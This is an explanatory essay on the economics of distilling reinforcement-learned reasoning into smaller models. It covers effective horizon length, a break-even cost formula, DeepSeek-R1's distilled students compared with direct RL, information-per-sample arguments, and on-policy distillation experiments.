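# Distillation of reinforcement-learned reasoning and the cost of long-horizon training

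## What would it mean to pay for long-horizon training once?

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. Engineers long used it mainly to make small, cheap copies of large models. Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on the written reasoning of its model R1, developers have also used it to pass on the ability to work through a hard problem at length before answering. Training that ability is expensive because it usually takes reinforcement learning, in which a model makes a very large number of long attempts and learns little from each. If other models can get most of the benefit from the text of those attempts, a developer, or even the whole industry, may need to pay for the reinforcement learning only once.

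### One problem, 10,000 tokens, one mark

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot of mathematics, but nobody has yet trained it to keep working on a problem until it gets the right answer.

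Suppose a developer gives this model a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. The model writes 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 English words. It tries a substitution, drops it, counts cases, finds that it has counted one case twice, and ends with the answer 116. This complete attempt is called an episode, or rollout. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits such an output into a reasoning trace and an answer, and separates the part a program can check from the rest. In mathematics the checkable part is the final answer, while in other tasks it can be code or a sequence of actions. When the output is used to train another model, the working and the answer stay together, and "reasoning trace" means all 10,000 tokens.

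In reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, a program compares the model's answer, 116, with the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match or 0 for a miss. The model attempts the same problem perhaps sixteen times. The training algorithm then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable, and moves on to the next of many thousands of problems. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so if the model spent 3,000 tokens on useless steps and still arrived at 116, the algorithm makes those steps more probable too. The useless steps average out only over many attempts. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which steps earned the reward "credit assignment".

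A developer can also use the finished trace to train a different model to predict each token from the ones before it. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same operation as pre-training but applied to a much smaller set of chosen examples. The second model makes no attempt of its own and receives no grade; the trace supplies a target at each of the 10,000 positions. The model that wrote the trace is the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and the procedure is called trace distillation. Developers use both RL and SFT, sometimes within one family of models. Hariri and colleagues list R1 as a product of RL and Phi-4-reasoning as a product of SFT on curated traces, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a round of RL after SFT.

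### Effective horizon length

The 10,000-token problem is naturally called "long-horizon", a phrase with several meanings, only one of which concerns the cost of training. That meaning comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy on how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defines effective horizon length as "how much data the model must process (on average)" before one can tell, "with a given level of confidence", "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance ...". A perturbation is a small change to the parameters, like those training makes at every step. Cotra leaves the level of confidence open. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reprints this definition.

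In the running example, suppose a small change raises the model's success rate from 50% to 51%. To tell the old version from the new one by a margin of two standard errors, each version has to attempt about 20,000 problems, which takes 200 million tokens per version at 10,000 tokens per attempt. If the attempts are 20,000 tokens long, still with one mark at the end, each version needs the same number of attempts but 400 million tokens. A different size of change or level of confidence would alter both totals, but the second would still be twice the first.

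Cotra measures the horizon in subjective seconds. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second, or about three or four words of text. The 10,000-token attempt therefore lasts between 31 and 42 subjective minutes, regardless of hardware speed. Her estimate of training compute is proportional to the horizon, so for a model of a given size, ten times the horizon means ten times the computation.

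*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a write-up of research done at Epoch, gives a reason to expect training cost to grow roughly in proportion to horizon length. Training uses samples to estimate which direction to move the parameters in. In RL, the noise in that estimate grows with the length of the feedback loop, so averaging it away takes proportionally more samples. However, the write-up calls the empirical evidence inconclusive and the theoretical evidence only weakly positive. A more recent study of language models, *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, supports the general direction. It used tasks with identical decision rules that differed only in how many actions the agent needed to finish. Longer sequences alone made RL severely unstable, because the agent had trouble both finding successful sequences and assigning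 credit within them. This suggests that length makes training harder, but it does not establish that doubling the horizon doubles the cost, because instability is not the same as needing more data.

Effective horizon length can be much shorter than an episode, even when the only mark arrives at the end, as in the running example. Cotra points out that a game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system reached strong play with a horizon of about two minutes. Most of its strength lay in fast combat, and its whole-game strategy only had to be decent. She also gives an artificial case of a body with many moving parts, which must learn both how to move at all (feedback after one step) and which direction to go (feedback after 10,000 steps). If the quick skill makes up 99% of what there is to learn and the slow skill 1%, the average horizon is (99 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 100, or about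 101 steps. She is unsure how far real training resembles this. Something similar applies to the mathematics problem, where pre-training has already taught the model to write sentences and do routine algebra, so RL does not have to teach those skills from one mark per 10,000 tokens.

The effective horizon can also be longer than the episode. Cotra's list of things that lengthen it includes noisy rewards, consequences that are delayed or depend on luck, and rare inputs that matter a lot. For example, a model could take a few minutes to write an investment recommendation whose quality nobody can judge for five years. Even then, Cotra notes, the model need not run for all five years, and simulating its surroundings probably takes much less compute than running the model, which shortens the effective horizon.

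RL theory defines a separate horizon using a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The algorithm multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, so rewards further off than about 1/(1 − γ) steps hardly count. With γ = 0.999, that is 1,000 steps. Textbooks sometimes call this number the effective horizon too, but an engineer chooses it, and it doesn't measure how much data the problem requires. At γ = 0.999, a reward at the end of 10,000 tokens would have a weight of about 0.00005 at the first token, which is one reason RL on reasoning commonly sets γ to 1, meaning no discounting.

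The "time horizon" used by the evaluation group METR measures what a finished model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the duration of the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, with duration measured by how long people take. A student might have a long time horizon in METR's sense even though its own training never involved a long effective horizon in Cotra's sense. Any saving from distillation would have to come from that difference.

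Cotra anticipated part of this in 2020, when she listed imitation as one way to shorten an effective horizon. If a model is trained to produce behaviour that is hard to distinguish from transcripts of human experts, the feedback no longer has to wait for the outcome. Distillation replaces the human experts with a trained model. The student then has a short horizon however long the trace is, but only because the teacher has already been trained with a long horizon.

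### The accounting

Let R be the cost of giving one model the ability by RL. If every model gets its own RL, n models cost n·R.

With distillation there is a fixed cost F, which covers the teacher's RL and the writing of the traces, including the traces that the developer throws away because the answer was wrong. After that each student costs c, the price of fine-tuning it on the traces. The total for n students is F + n·c, and the average per student is

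F/n + c.

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero and the average falls towards c. This spreading of a fixed cost over everyone who benefits from it is amortization. Distillation is cheaper than separate RL runs when F + n·c is less than n·R, that is, when

n > F / (R − c),

provided that c is smaller than R. If it isn't, no number of students will recover the fixed cost.

In an invented example, R is 100 and F is 150. If each student costs 1, the threshold is 150/99, or about 1.5, so distillation is ahead by the second student. If each student costs 50, the threshold is 3, and distillation is ahead by the fourth. If each costs 90, the threshold is 15, and it takes sixteen students. The number of students needed therefore rises slowly with c while c is small, and steeply as c approaches R.

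F can be large, because the teacher is often much larger than its students. If F is 1,000 and the other figures are the same as in the cheap case, the threshold rises to just over ten. But the teacher may be a product that the developer would have trained anyway. The only extra expense is then writing the traces, and if that costs 20, the first student repays it. This lower figure is the right one for a company deciding whether to add a small model to its range, but an estimate of what the ability costs the world as a whole should include the teacher's RL, because someone still paid for it.

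The claim that long-horizon training is "paid once" therefore rests on four conditions:

1. The cost per student, c, is far below R.
2. The student really gains the ability that its own RL would have given it.
3. Nobody has to repeat the teacher's run for later students.
4. The traces are available to whoever trains the student.

The formula assumes the second condition, since it compares n distilled models with n RL-trained models as if they were equally good. If the students only learn the style of long reasoning, or do well on problems like those in the traces but badly elsewhere, then c is the cost of a less capable model and isn't comparable with R.

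If either of the last two conditions fails, there are extra fixed costs. If n students need m separate teacher runs, the total cost is m·F + n·c, and the average per student is (m/n)·F + c. The extra runs may be needed because the old traces are too easy for a stronger student, because a new kind of task calls for a new teacher, or because five companies keep their traces private and each train a teacher for much the same ability. The formula is the same in each case, and the average depends on how many students each run serves. If that number keeps growing, the average falls towards c. If it settles at four, for example, the average never drops below F/4 + c, and the long-horizon cost is a recurring one that students share.

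Every new base model needs its own pre-training, at a cost P, whether RL or distillation follows. P appears on both sides of the break-even condition and cancels out, but it affects how large the saving is as a share of the total cost. Suppose again that R is 100 and c is 1, with so many students that F/n is negligible. If pre-training costs 1,000, distillation lowers the cost of a new model from 1,100 to 1,001, a saving of 9%. If pre-training costs 100, distillation lowers the cost from 200 to 101, a saving of nearly 50%.

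## What did DeepSeek show by fine-tuning small models on R1's reasoning?

The best-known evidence that a student can gain its teacher's ability comes from the six small models that DeepSeek released with R1, none of which had any RL of its own. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1 and these six models, and what happened when it gave one of the small base models RL instead of distillation.

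### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. It trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, from this base with RL alone. In each training step, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per attempt. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the limit to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the length of the attempts jumped. Training ended after 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

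The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other fifteen at the same question. From the reward r_i of attempt i it computes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training makes an attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Suppose the score depends only on correctness, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

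DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model's pass@1 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over repeated attempts to reduce noise.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in stages, starting again from the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It fine-tuned this model on a few thousand R1-Zero traces, rewritten in a more natural style, and then ran RL on reasoning problems with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it collected a large set of traces from the resulting model, added other material, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. A final 1,700-step round of RL covered general helpfulness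 and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

DeepSeek trained the six small models on the dataset from the third of these stages. It loosely describes the examples as R1's output, but according to its more detailed account, the reasoning traces came from an unfinished R1, the checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) after the first round of RL.

### The 804,745 examples

The teacher generated several attempts at each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only those with a correct answer. It checked many answers with fixed rules and used DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to compare others with a reference solution. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more, on tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, came partly from DeepSeek-V3's training data.

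| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

Multiplying the number of examples by their average length gives about 4.3 billion tokens, over 90% of them in mathematics and code.

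The traces include the teacher model's checks of its own work. In a mathematics example that DeepSeek printed, the model derives a formula, writes that it "seems too simplified", rechecks the derivation in five numbered steps, and only then uses the formula to reach the answer, 12. A student model trained on this trace has to predict the statement of doubt and the checking as well as the algebra.

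Suppose q is the question and c is the trace, made up of the tokens c_1 to c_T. The student, with parameters θ, assigns each token a probability π_θ given everything before it. The loss that training tries to reduce is

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(c_t | q, c_1, …, c_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T,

averaged over all the examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, write the same loss for the trace as a whole, as −log π_θ(c | q). The two forms agree because the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.11 to the loss. If it gives the token a probability of 0.01, the position adds 4.6. The pressure to change is therefore greatest where the teacher wrote something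 that the student would not have written.

DeepSeek fine-tuned each of six models for two to three epochs (complete passes through the training set). Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek did not train them with RL, although it expected that RL would raise their scores substantially.

### How close the students came

The scores below date from around R1's release, and all three tests are too easy for later models. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems. All figures are pass@1 percentages.

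| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 after its first RL round (the teacher) | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base after fine-tuning on the same set | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
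| R1, finished | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of the finished R1's score on AIME and 87% on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. On AIME it scored only 1.4 points below the checkpoint that generated its training traces, but it was 8.6 points below on GPQA Diamond and 6.3 below on LiveCodeBench.

The DeepSeek-V3-Base row shows a fresh copy of the base model after it had trained on the traces but before it had any RL of its own. DeepSeek treats this model as an intermediate step towards R1, but it was in effect a student, and it scored slightly higher than its teacher on all three tests, possibly because the traces included only successful attempts. The four-point lead on AIME is weak evidence, since each of the 30 problems counts for 3.3 points. Still, on these tests a student as large as its teacher seems to have lost nothing by skipping RL. This was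 the easiest possible case, because teacher and student came from the same base.

DeepSeek points out that its 1.5B student beat much larger commercial models on mathematics, but the student trailed one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on science and coding. On the AIME mathematics test, the student scored 28.9 and GPT-4o scored 9.3. GPT-4o led by 49.9 to 33.8 on GPQA Diamond, which tests science, and by 32.9 to 16.9 on LiveCodeBench, which tests coding. Random guessing would score about 25 on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. A very small model may lack scientific knowledge that careful reasoning can't replace, or the training set may have had too few science examples. DeepSeek's table of student scores leaves out the six starting models, so it doesn't show how much the traces added to what those models could already do.

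Some AIME 2024 problems might also have been in the training data. DeepSeek took its mathematics examples from competitions before 2023 and removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test problem, but it acknowledges that a paraphrase would get through. R1 itself scored 75% on the 2025 exam, which took place after its release. The best check on student models in these sources comes from a separate project, Light-R1. Zhang and colleagues report that it fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B on about 79,000 R1 traces, after screening them against the test problems, and that the resulting model scored 73.0 on AIME 2024 and 64.3 on AIME 2025. The 2024 figures may therefore be somewhat inflated, but most of the ability carried over to the later exam.

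### The same base model with RL of its own

The students' high scores left open whether RL could have trained a small model just as well as distillation. To find out, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B, the base of its 32B student, for more than 10,000 steps on problems in mathematics, code and science. Each step again used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million attempts.

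| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The difference on AIME is seven to eight problems out of 30. Taking the RL-trained model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score to 60.0, still well below the student's single-attempt score.

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on a 7B and a 16B model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their outputs grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves and didn't make good use of the extra length. RL can still help at that size. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B with RL for about 10,000 steps, and it scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, against 7.9 for the instruction-tuned version. The 7B student in the first table scored 55.5, though it was built on a newer Qwen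 model.

Both versions of the 32B model began with the same parameters. The fine-tuned version reached 72.6, so the RL version's 47.0 is not the limit for a network of this size. Better parameters existed, but more than 10,000 steps of RL did not reach them. Either a small model needs an impractical amount of RL to get there on its own, or DeepSeek's RL recipe was not very good for this model.

### Better RL on the same base

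Other researchers soon showed that the training recipe was part of the problem. In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported in *DAPO* that its first RL run on the same 32B base, with plain GRPO, scored only 30 on AIME 2024. A series of changes raised the score to 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

The last change added eight points. The DAPO team dropped questions on which all sixteen attempts were right or all were wrong, because these give GRPO no training signal, and kept sampling until it had a full batch of questions with mixed results. An earlier change added six points by excluding attempts that ran into the length limit from training. The standard procedure penalised these attempts even if their reasoning was sound up to that point. The team also loosened a cap on how quickly training could make an unlikely token more probable, which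 kept the model trying different approaches. Giving every token equal weight, whatever the length of its attempt, added one more point.

A month later, ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) reached 60.4 on the same base model within 5,000 steps. It uses a second network, called a value model, to estimate the chance of success from each point in an attempt, so the algorithm can give some tokens more credit than others. VAPO also applies the next-token loss to the model's own correct attempts, which adds a small element of distillation with the model as its own teacher.

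DeepSeek's 25.6-point gap between RL and distillation shrank to 22.6 points with DAPO and 12.2 with VAPO, so about half of it had come from the choice of RL method. Nothing suggests that VAPO is the limit, and others may have since scored higher on this base model.

These figures are not perfectly comparable. The DAPO team trained only on mathematics, which should help on a mathematics exam, while DeepSeek also trained on code and science. The two groups also tested with different sampling settings and length limits, and Hariri and colleagues warn that such differences make scores hard to compare across studies. These testing differences could easily explain the three points between DeepSeek's 47 and DAPO's 50. Half the number of steps also does not mean half the computation, because DAPO generates attempts that it then discards.

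Distillation has replicated better. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that another group fine-tuned the same 32B base on 1.4 million public examples with reasoning traces from R1 and scored 72.7 on AIME 2024, almost exactly DeepSeek's result. That group did not report screening its data for test problems, so the match is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. A more recent RL method, *Re²* (2026), improved on DAPO with the 14B Qwen base but stayed below 30 on AIME, where DeepSeek's distilled model from the same base scored 69.7. If the RL runs were much smaller than DeepSeek's, the low score is weak evidence of what RL could achieve with that base.

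### What the comparison measured

Both sides of DeepSeek's comparison involved reinforcement learning (RL), although people often summarise the result as "distillation beats reinforcement learning". One side applied RL to a small model. The other applied RL to a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned the small model on its traces. Nearly the same RL recipe produced 47.0 on the 32B base and 77.9 on the large model, although the large model also had a higher length limit near the end of training.

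A cleaner test of the two training methods, which DeepSeek's comparison doesn't include, would fine-tune a fresh copy of the 32B base on correct traces from the 47.0 model. If the copy also scored about 47, the advantage of distillation would come from the better teacher and not from fine-tuning itself. The better teacher is the more likely explanation, because in the closest available comparison, a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3-Base ended up near the level of its equally large teacher.

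This is not really an objection on cost, because if RL works much better on a large model and the result can pass to small ones, a developer has reason to do the RL once, on the large model. But the experiment doesn't show how much a developer saves. DeepSeek writes that RL on small models takes "enormous computational power", but it gives GPU hours only for R1 and not for the 32B run, so we have no value for R in the break-even formula. A developer who wanted only one 32B model, and had to train the 671B teacher to get it, might well have spent less by using direct RL and accepting the lower score.

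One of DeepSeek's two conclusions was that distilling a stronger model gives excellent results, while a small model trained by large-scale RL needs a great deal of computation and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". The DAPO and VAPO results are consistent with this conclusion because it is hedged with "may", but they suggest that distillation's advantage is much smaller than it appeared in DeepSeek's own run.

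DeepSeek's other conclusion was that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond "the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more RL. None of its experiments tests this directly, but the scores are consistent with it. None of the six small students matched the finished R1 on any of the three tests, or even the unfinished version that generated their training data. Qwen2.5-32B reached 72.6 without RL of its own because it was trained on the outputs of a far larger model that had already reached 74.0 through RL.

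## Why does a student need less compute than its teacher did?

Qwen2.5-32B scored higher after fine-tuning on R1's traces than after RL on five million of its own attempts. R1's quality as a teacher probably explains much of the difference, but the student also has less to do, because it copies a way of solving problems that RL would have to find.

Suppose a base model solves the counting problem whose answer is 116 only when it goes back and checks its cases, which it does in one attempt out of 1,000. RL then needs about 1,000 attempts, or 10 million tokens, for each success. If the attempts are in groups of sixteen, only 1.6% of the groups contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the others. Each success makes the check only a little more probable, so the model has to produce it many times. A student that trains on a successful trace sees the check in its first example and doesn't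 have to generate the 999 failures.

### At most one bit for 10,000 tokens

Researchers often put numbers on this difference by counting bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the news of whether an attempt succeeded is worth on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

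*bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses this formula to show that a right-or-wrong reward, which the model gets only after writing all 10,000 tokens, carries at most one bit and usually less. The reward carries 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0.011 bits at one in 1,000.

The student can learn from every token of a trace. If the student assigns probability p to the teacher's next token, seeing that token provides −log₂ p bits, which is 0.074 bits at a probability of 95% and 2 bits at 25%. Suppose the student assigns 95% to the teacher's token at 9,000 positions of a 10,000-token trace and 25% at the other 1,000. The trace then provides 9,000 × 0.074 + 1,000 × 2, or about 2,670 bits, while an RL attempt of the same length provides at most 1 bit.

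Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* says that RL provides O(1) bits per episode, while supervised learning "arguably" provides O(N), where N is the number of tokens. This means that the information from RL stays below a fixed limit however long the episode is, while the information from supervised learning grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens. The number of bits per token is uncertain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a student that knew nothing would get about 17 bits from each one. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the storage capacity of GPT-4 at about 3 bits per token of its training data. A student that already writes fluent mathematics would get far less than that from most tokens, because it could have predicted them.

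Indirect evidence that RL passes on very little information comes from LoRA, a method that freezes a network and trains a small add-on instead. Thinking Machines Lab ran RL on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run could supply about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest possible add-on, with 3 million parameters, worked as well as training the full network. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

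DeepSeek's dataset for training R1's students contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, it holds 430 million bits, about eighty times the most that R1-Zero could have learned from its rewards. Most of the information in the traces must therefore be about things other than what the rewards taught, such as phrasing, variable names and the order of routine steps.

This is why nobody should read O(N) against O(1) as a speed-up of several thousand times. Both are upper bounds on the information that arrives, and neither measures how much of it helps. An extreme case makes the gap obvious. Let a model write a trace and then train on it. Most tokens had a probability below 1, so the formula credits the trace with hundreds or thousands of bits. Yet averaged over everything that the model π_θ might write, the push on its parameters is zero:

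E[∇ log π_θ(x)] = 0, for x drawn from π_θ.

When a model is trained on its own samples, the training updates towards one continuation cancel, on average, the updates towards the others. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports a trial of this on Qwen3-32B, in which every practical learning rate lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, perhaps because each finite batch differs by chance from the model's average behaviour.

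A developer can train a model on only its own correct attempts. The filter adds the same right-or-wrong information that RL would have used, and the thousands of other bits in each attempt add nothing on average. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), this self-training works less well than RL in practice, although the essay gives no figures. The essay suggests, in what it labels speculation, that RL's few bits all concern success, while next-token training also pushes the model towards many incidental choices that act as noise. If that is right, a student learns more from a trace than from a reward only where the teacher's tokens differ from its own in ways that affect the answer.

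### On-policy distillation

Trace distillation has a weakness that counting bits doesn't reveal. The student practises on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue text of its own. If it makes an arithmetic slip at token 400 that the teacher never makes, no trace shows it what to do next. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempts. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace the idea back to research on robot control, and Thinking Machines Lab gives a simple version for language models:

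1. The student writes an attempt at a problem, as it would in RL.
2. The teacher processes the attempt in a single pass and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It writes nothing itself, which makes this much faster than producing a trace.
3. For each token, a program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's.
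4. The training algorithm uses the negative of that difference as the token's advantage. Tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does become more probable, and the rest become less so.

Averaged over the tokens that the student might write next, the difference in step 3 is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

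KL(π_θ ‖ π_teacher) = E[log π_θ(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t) − log π_teacher(x_(t+1) | x_1, …, x_t)], with x drawn from the student π_θ.

The reverse divergence is zero when student and teacher agree exactly, and positive otherwise. It is called "reverse" because it averages over text the student generates. Trace distillation averages over the teacher's tokens, so it reduces the forward divergence.

Suppose the student has just counted a case twice in the running problem, and only three tokens are possible next. The probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

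| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "So" | 0.30 | 0.07 | −1.46 |
| "Wait" | 0.10 | 0.90 | +2.20 |

The reverse KL at this position is 0.60 × 3.00 + 0.30 × 1.46 − 0.10 × 2.20, or about 2.0. The student will probably write "Therefore", and the advantage of −3.00 then makes that token less probable. But the penalty doesn't identify the right replacement. Song and Zheng explain that such an update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities, which gives "So" three times the boost of "Wait". The useful correction comes in the one attempt out of ten in which the student writes "Wait" and receives an advantage of +2.20.

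If the student gave "Wait" a probability of one in a million, it would almost never write it, so the correction would almost never come. Thinking Machines Lab therefore usually fine-tunes the student on ordinary traces first. Other implementations compare student and teacher on the 16 tokens that the student ranks highest, which helps when the right token ranks second or third but not when it falls outside the 16.

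One of the lab's examples shows how this scoring handles credit assignment. A question asked how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan, and the student treated it as plain arithmetic and gave a wrong number. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable given the reasoning before it. A right-or-wrong reward would have lowered the probability of every token in the attempt equally.

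### A horizon of about one token

The last choice in the algorithm is the discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards. RL on reasoning commonly uses 1, but Thinking Machines Lab used 0, so the student learns to choose each token without regard to later rewards. A higher value would be more correct in theory, because each token affects what comes after it, but the lab found that it didn't improve results.

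In the running example, RL gave one score for each attempt of 10,000 tokens. A teacher scores every token, and nothing the student writes afterwards changes that score. The student's effective horizon length, in Cotra's sense, therefore falls to about one token. This is an inference, since Thinking Machines Lab doesn't use Cotra's term, but it follows closely from her definition. It also applies to trace distillation, which has a target at every position. Training still needs many tokens to average out noise, but it no longer has to wait until the end of an attempt for feedback.

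Developers can even leave attempts unfinished. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) took 64 of a student's attempts at one problem and trained the student on only the first part of each, from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Training beyond the first 1,024 tokens added very little accuracy. They then trained separate copies of the student on different blocks of 1,024 tokens from the same attempts. Each copy closed about 92% of its gap to the teacher on its own block and between 46% and 70% of the gap on blocks it had not trained on.

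Much of the training signal from later tokens therefore repeats the signal from earlier ones. As Yao and colleagues write, "state count is not necessarily supervision count". This is a second reason N tokens do not make training N times as effective. Yao and colleagues also used this overlap to shorten training attempts, cutting off each batch at a random length, usually a short one. In mathematics, this gave slightly higher accuracy with about 45% of the usual compute per update.

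The useful signal is also concentrated in a minority of tokens. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher at 5.24 million positions in the student's attempts. The two ranked different tokens first at only 14% of positions, and the fifth of positions with the largest divergence accounted for 94% of the loss. Without training the student, they then replaced some of its tokens with the teacher's as it wrote. About 400 replacements per attempt raised the student's accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. About 25 replacements at the positions of greatest divergence also produced a large gain, with accuracy 15 to 18 points higher than when a similar number were made at random disagreements.

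That experiment supports the idea that token-by-token correction can give a student most of its teacher's advantage. But when Li and colleagues trained the student by on-policy distillation in the same study, its agreement with the teacher rose steadily while its accuracy sometimes stalled or fell. With its one-token horizon, the per-token score shows very quickly whether a change brings the student closer to the teacher, but not whether it produces more right answers. A student that can't match its teacher exactly can get closer to it without getting more answers right.

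### Distilling a model back into its own base

DeepSeek's comparison left open whether students do well because copying takes little compute or because their teachers are better. Thinking Machines Lab removed the second possibility by starting the teacher and student from the same network. It trained the teacher from Qwen3-8B-Base by RL on a set of mathematics problems. The student was a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, with no other fine-tuning, that learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation. Both runs trained a LoRA add-on of the same size.

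RL took 70 steps to reach its final level on the AIME mathematics exam, and the student recovered that level in fewer than 10. The lab describes this as 7 to 10 times fewer steps and estimates the saving in compute at 50 to 100 times. The rest of the saving must come from using less compute per step. RL needs attempts of nearly full length, because the model gets no credit for an unfinished answer, while the student learned well from shorter ones. The student could also use far fewer attempts per step, since each attempt gave a less noisy signal. The lab gives these reasons but no itemised calculation, so the step count is better supported than the compute estimate.

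In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, a separate group, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), counted the arithmetic operations. They ran RL on Qwen3-4B-Base and distilled the result back into the same base model. For a student with N parameters, RL takes about 10N operations per token: 2N to generate it, 2N to recompute its probability and 6N to update the network. On-policy distillation adds 2N for a teacher of the same size, or 20% more per token. Even so, the student matched its teacher's accuracy in mathematics with one-fiftieth of the operations RL needed, which implies about one-sixtieth of the tokens.

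The 50-fold saving depends on how many attempts the student makes at each problem. The student made one attempt and RL made eight. When the student also made eight, the saving fell to 6-fold. Most of the saving therefore comes from avoiding GRPO's comparison of several attempts at the same problem. GRPO requires this comparison because a single attempt's reward would equal the average, giving it an advantage of zero. The student can learn from a teacher's scores without comparing attempts, so each attempt can be at a new problem.

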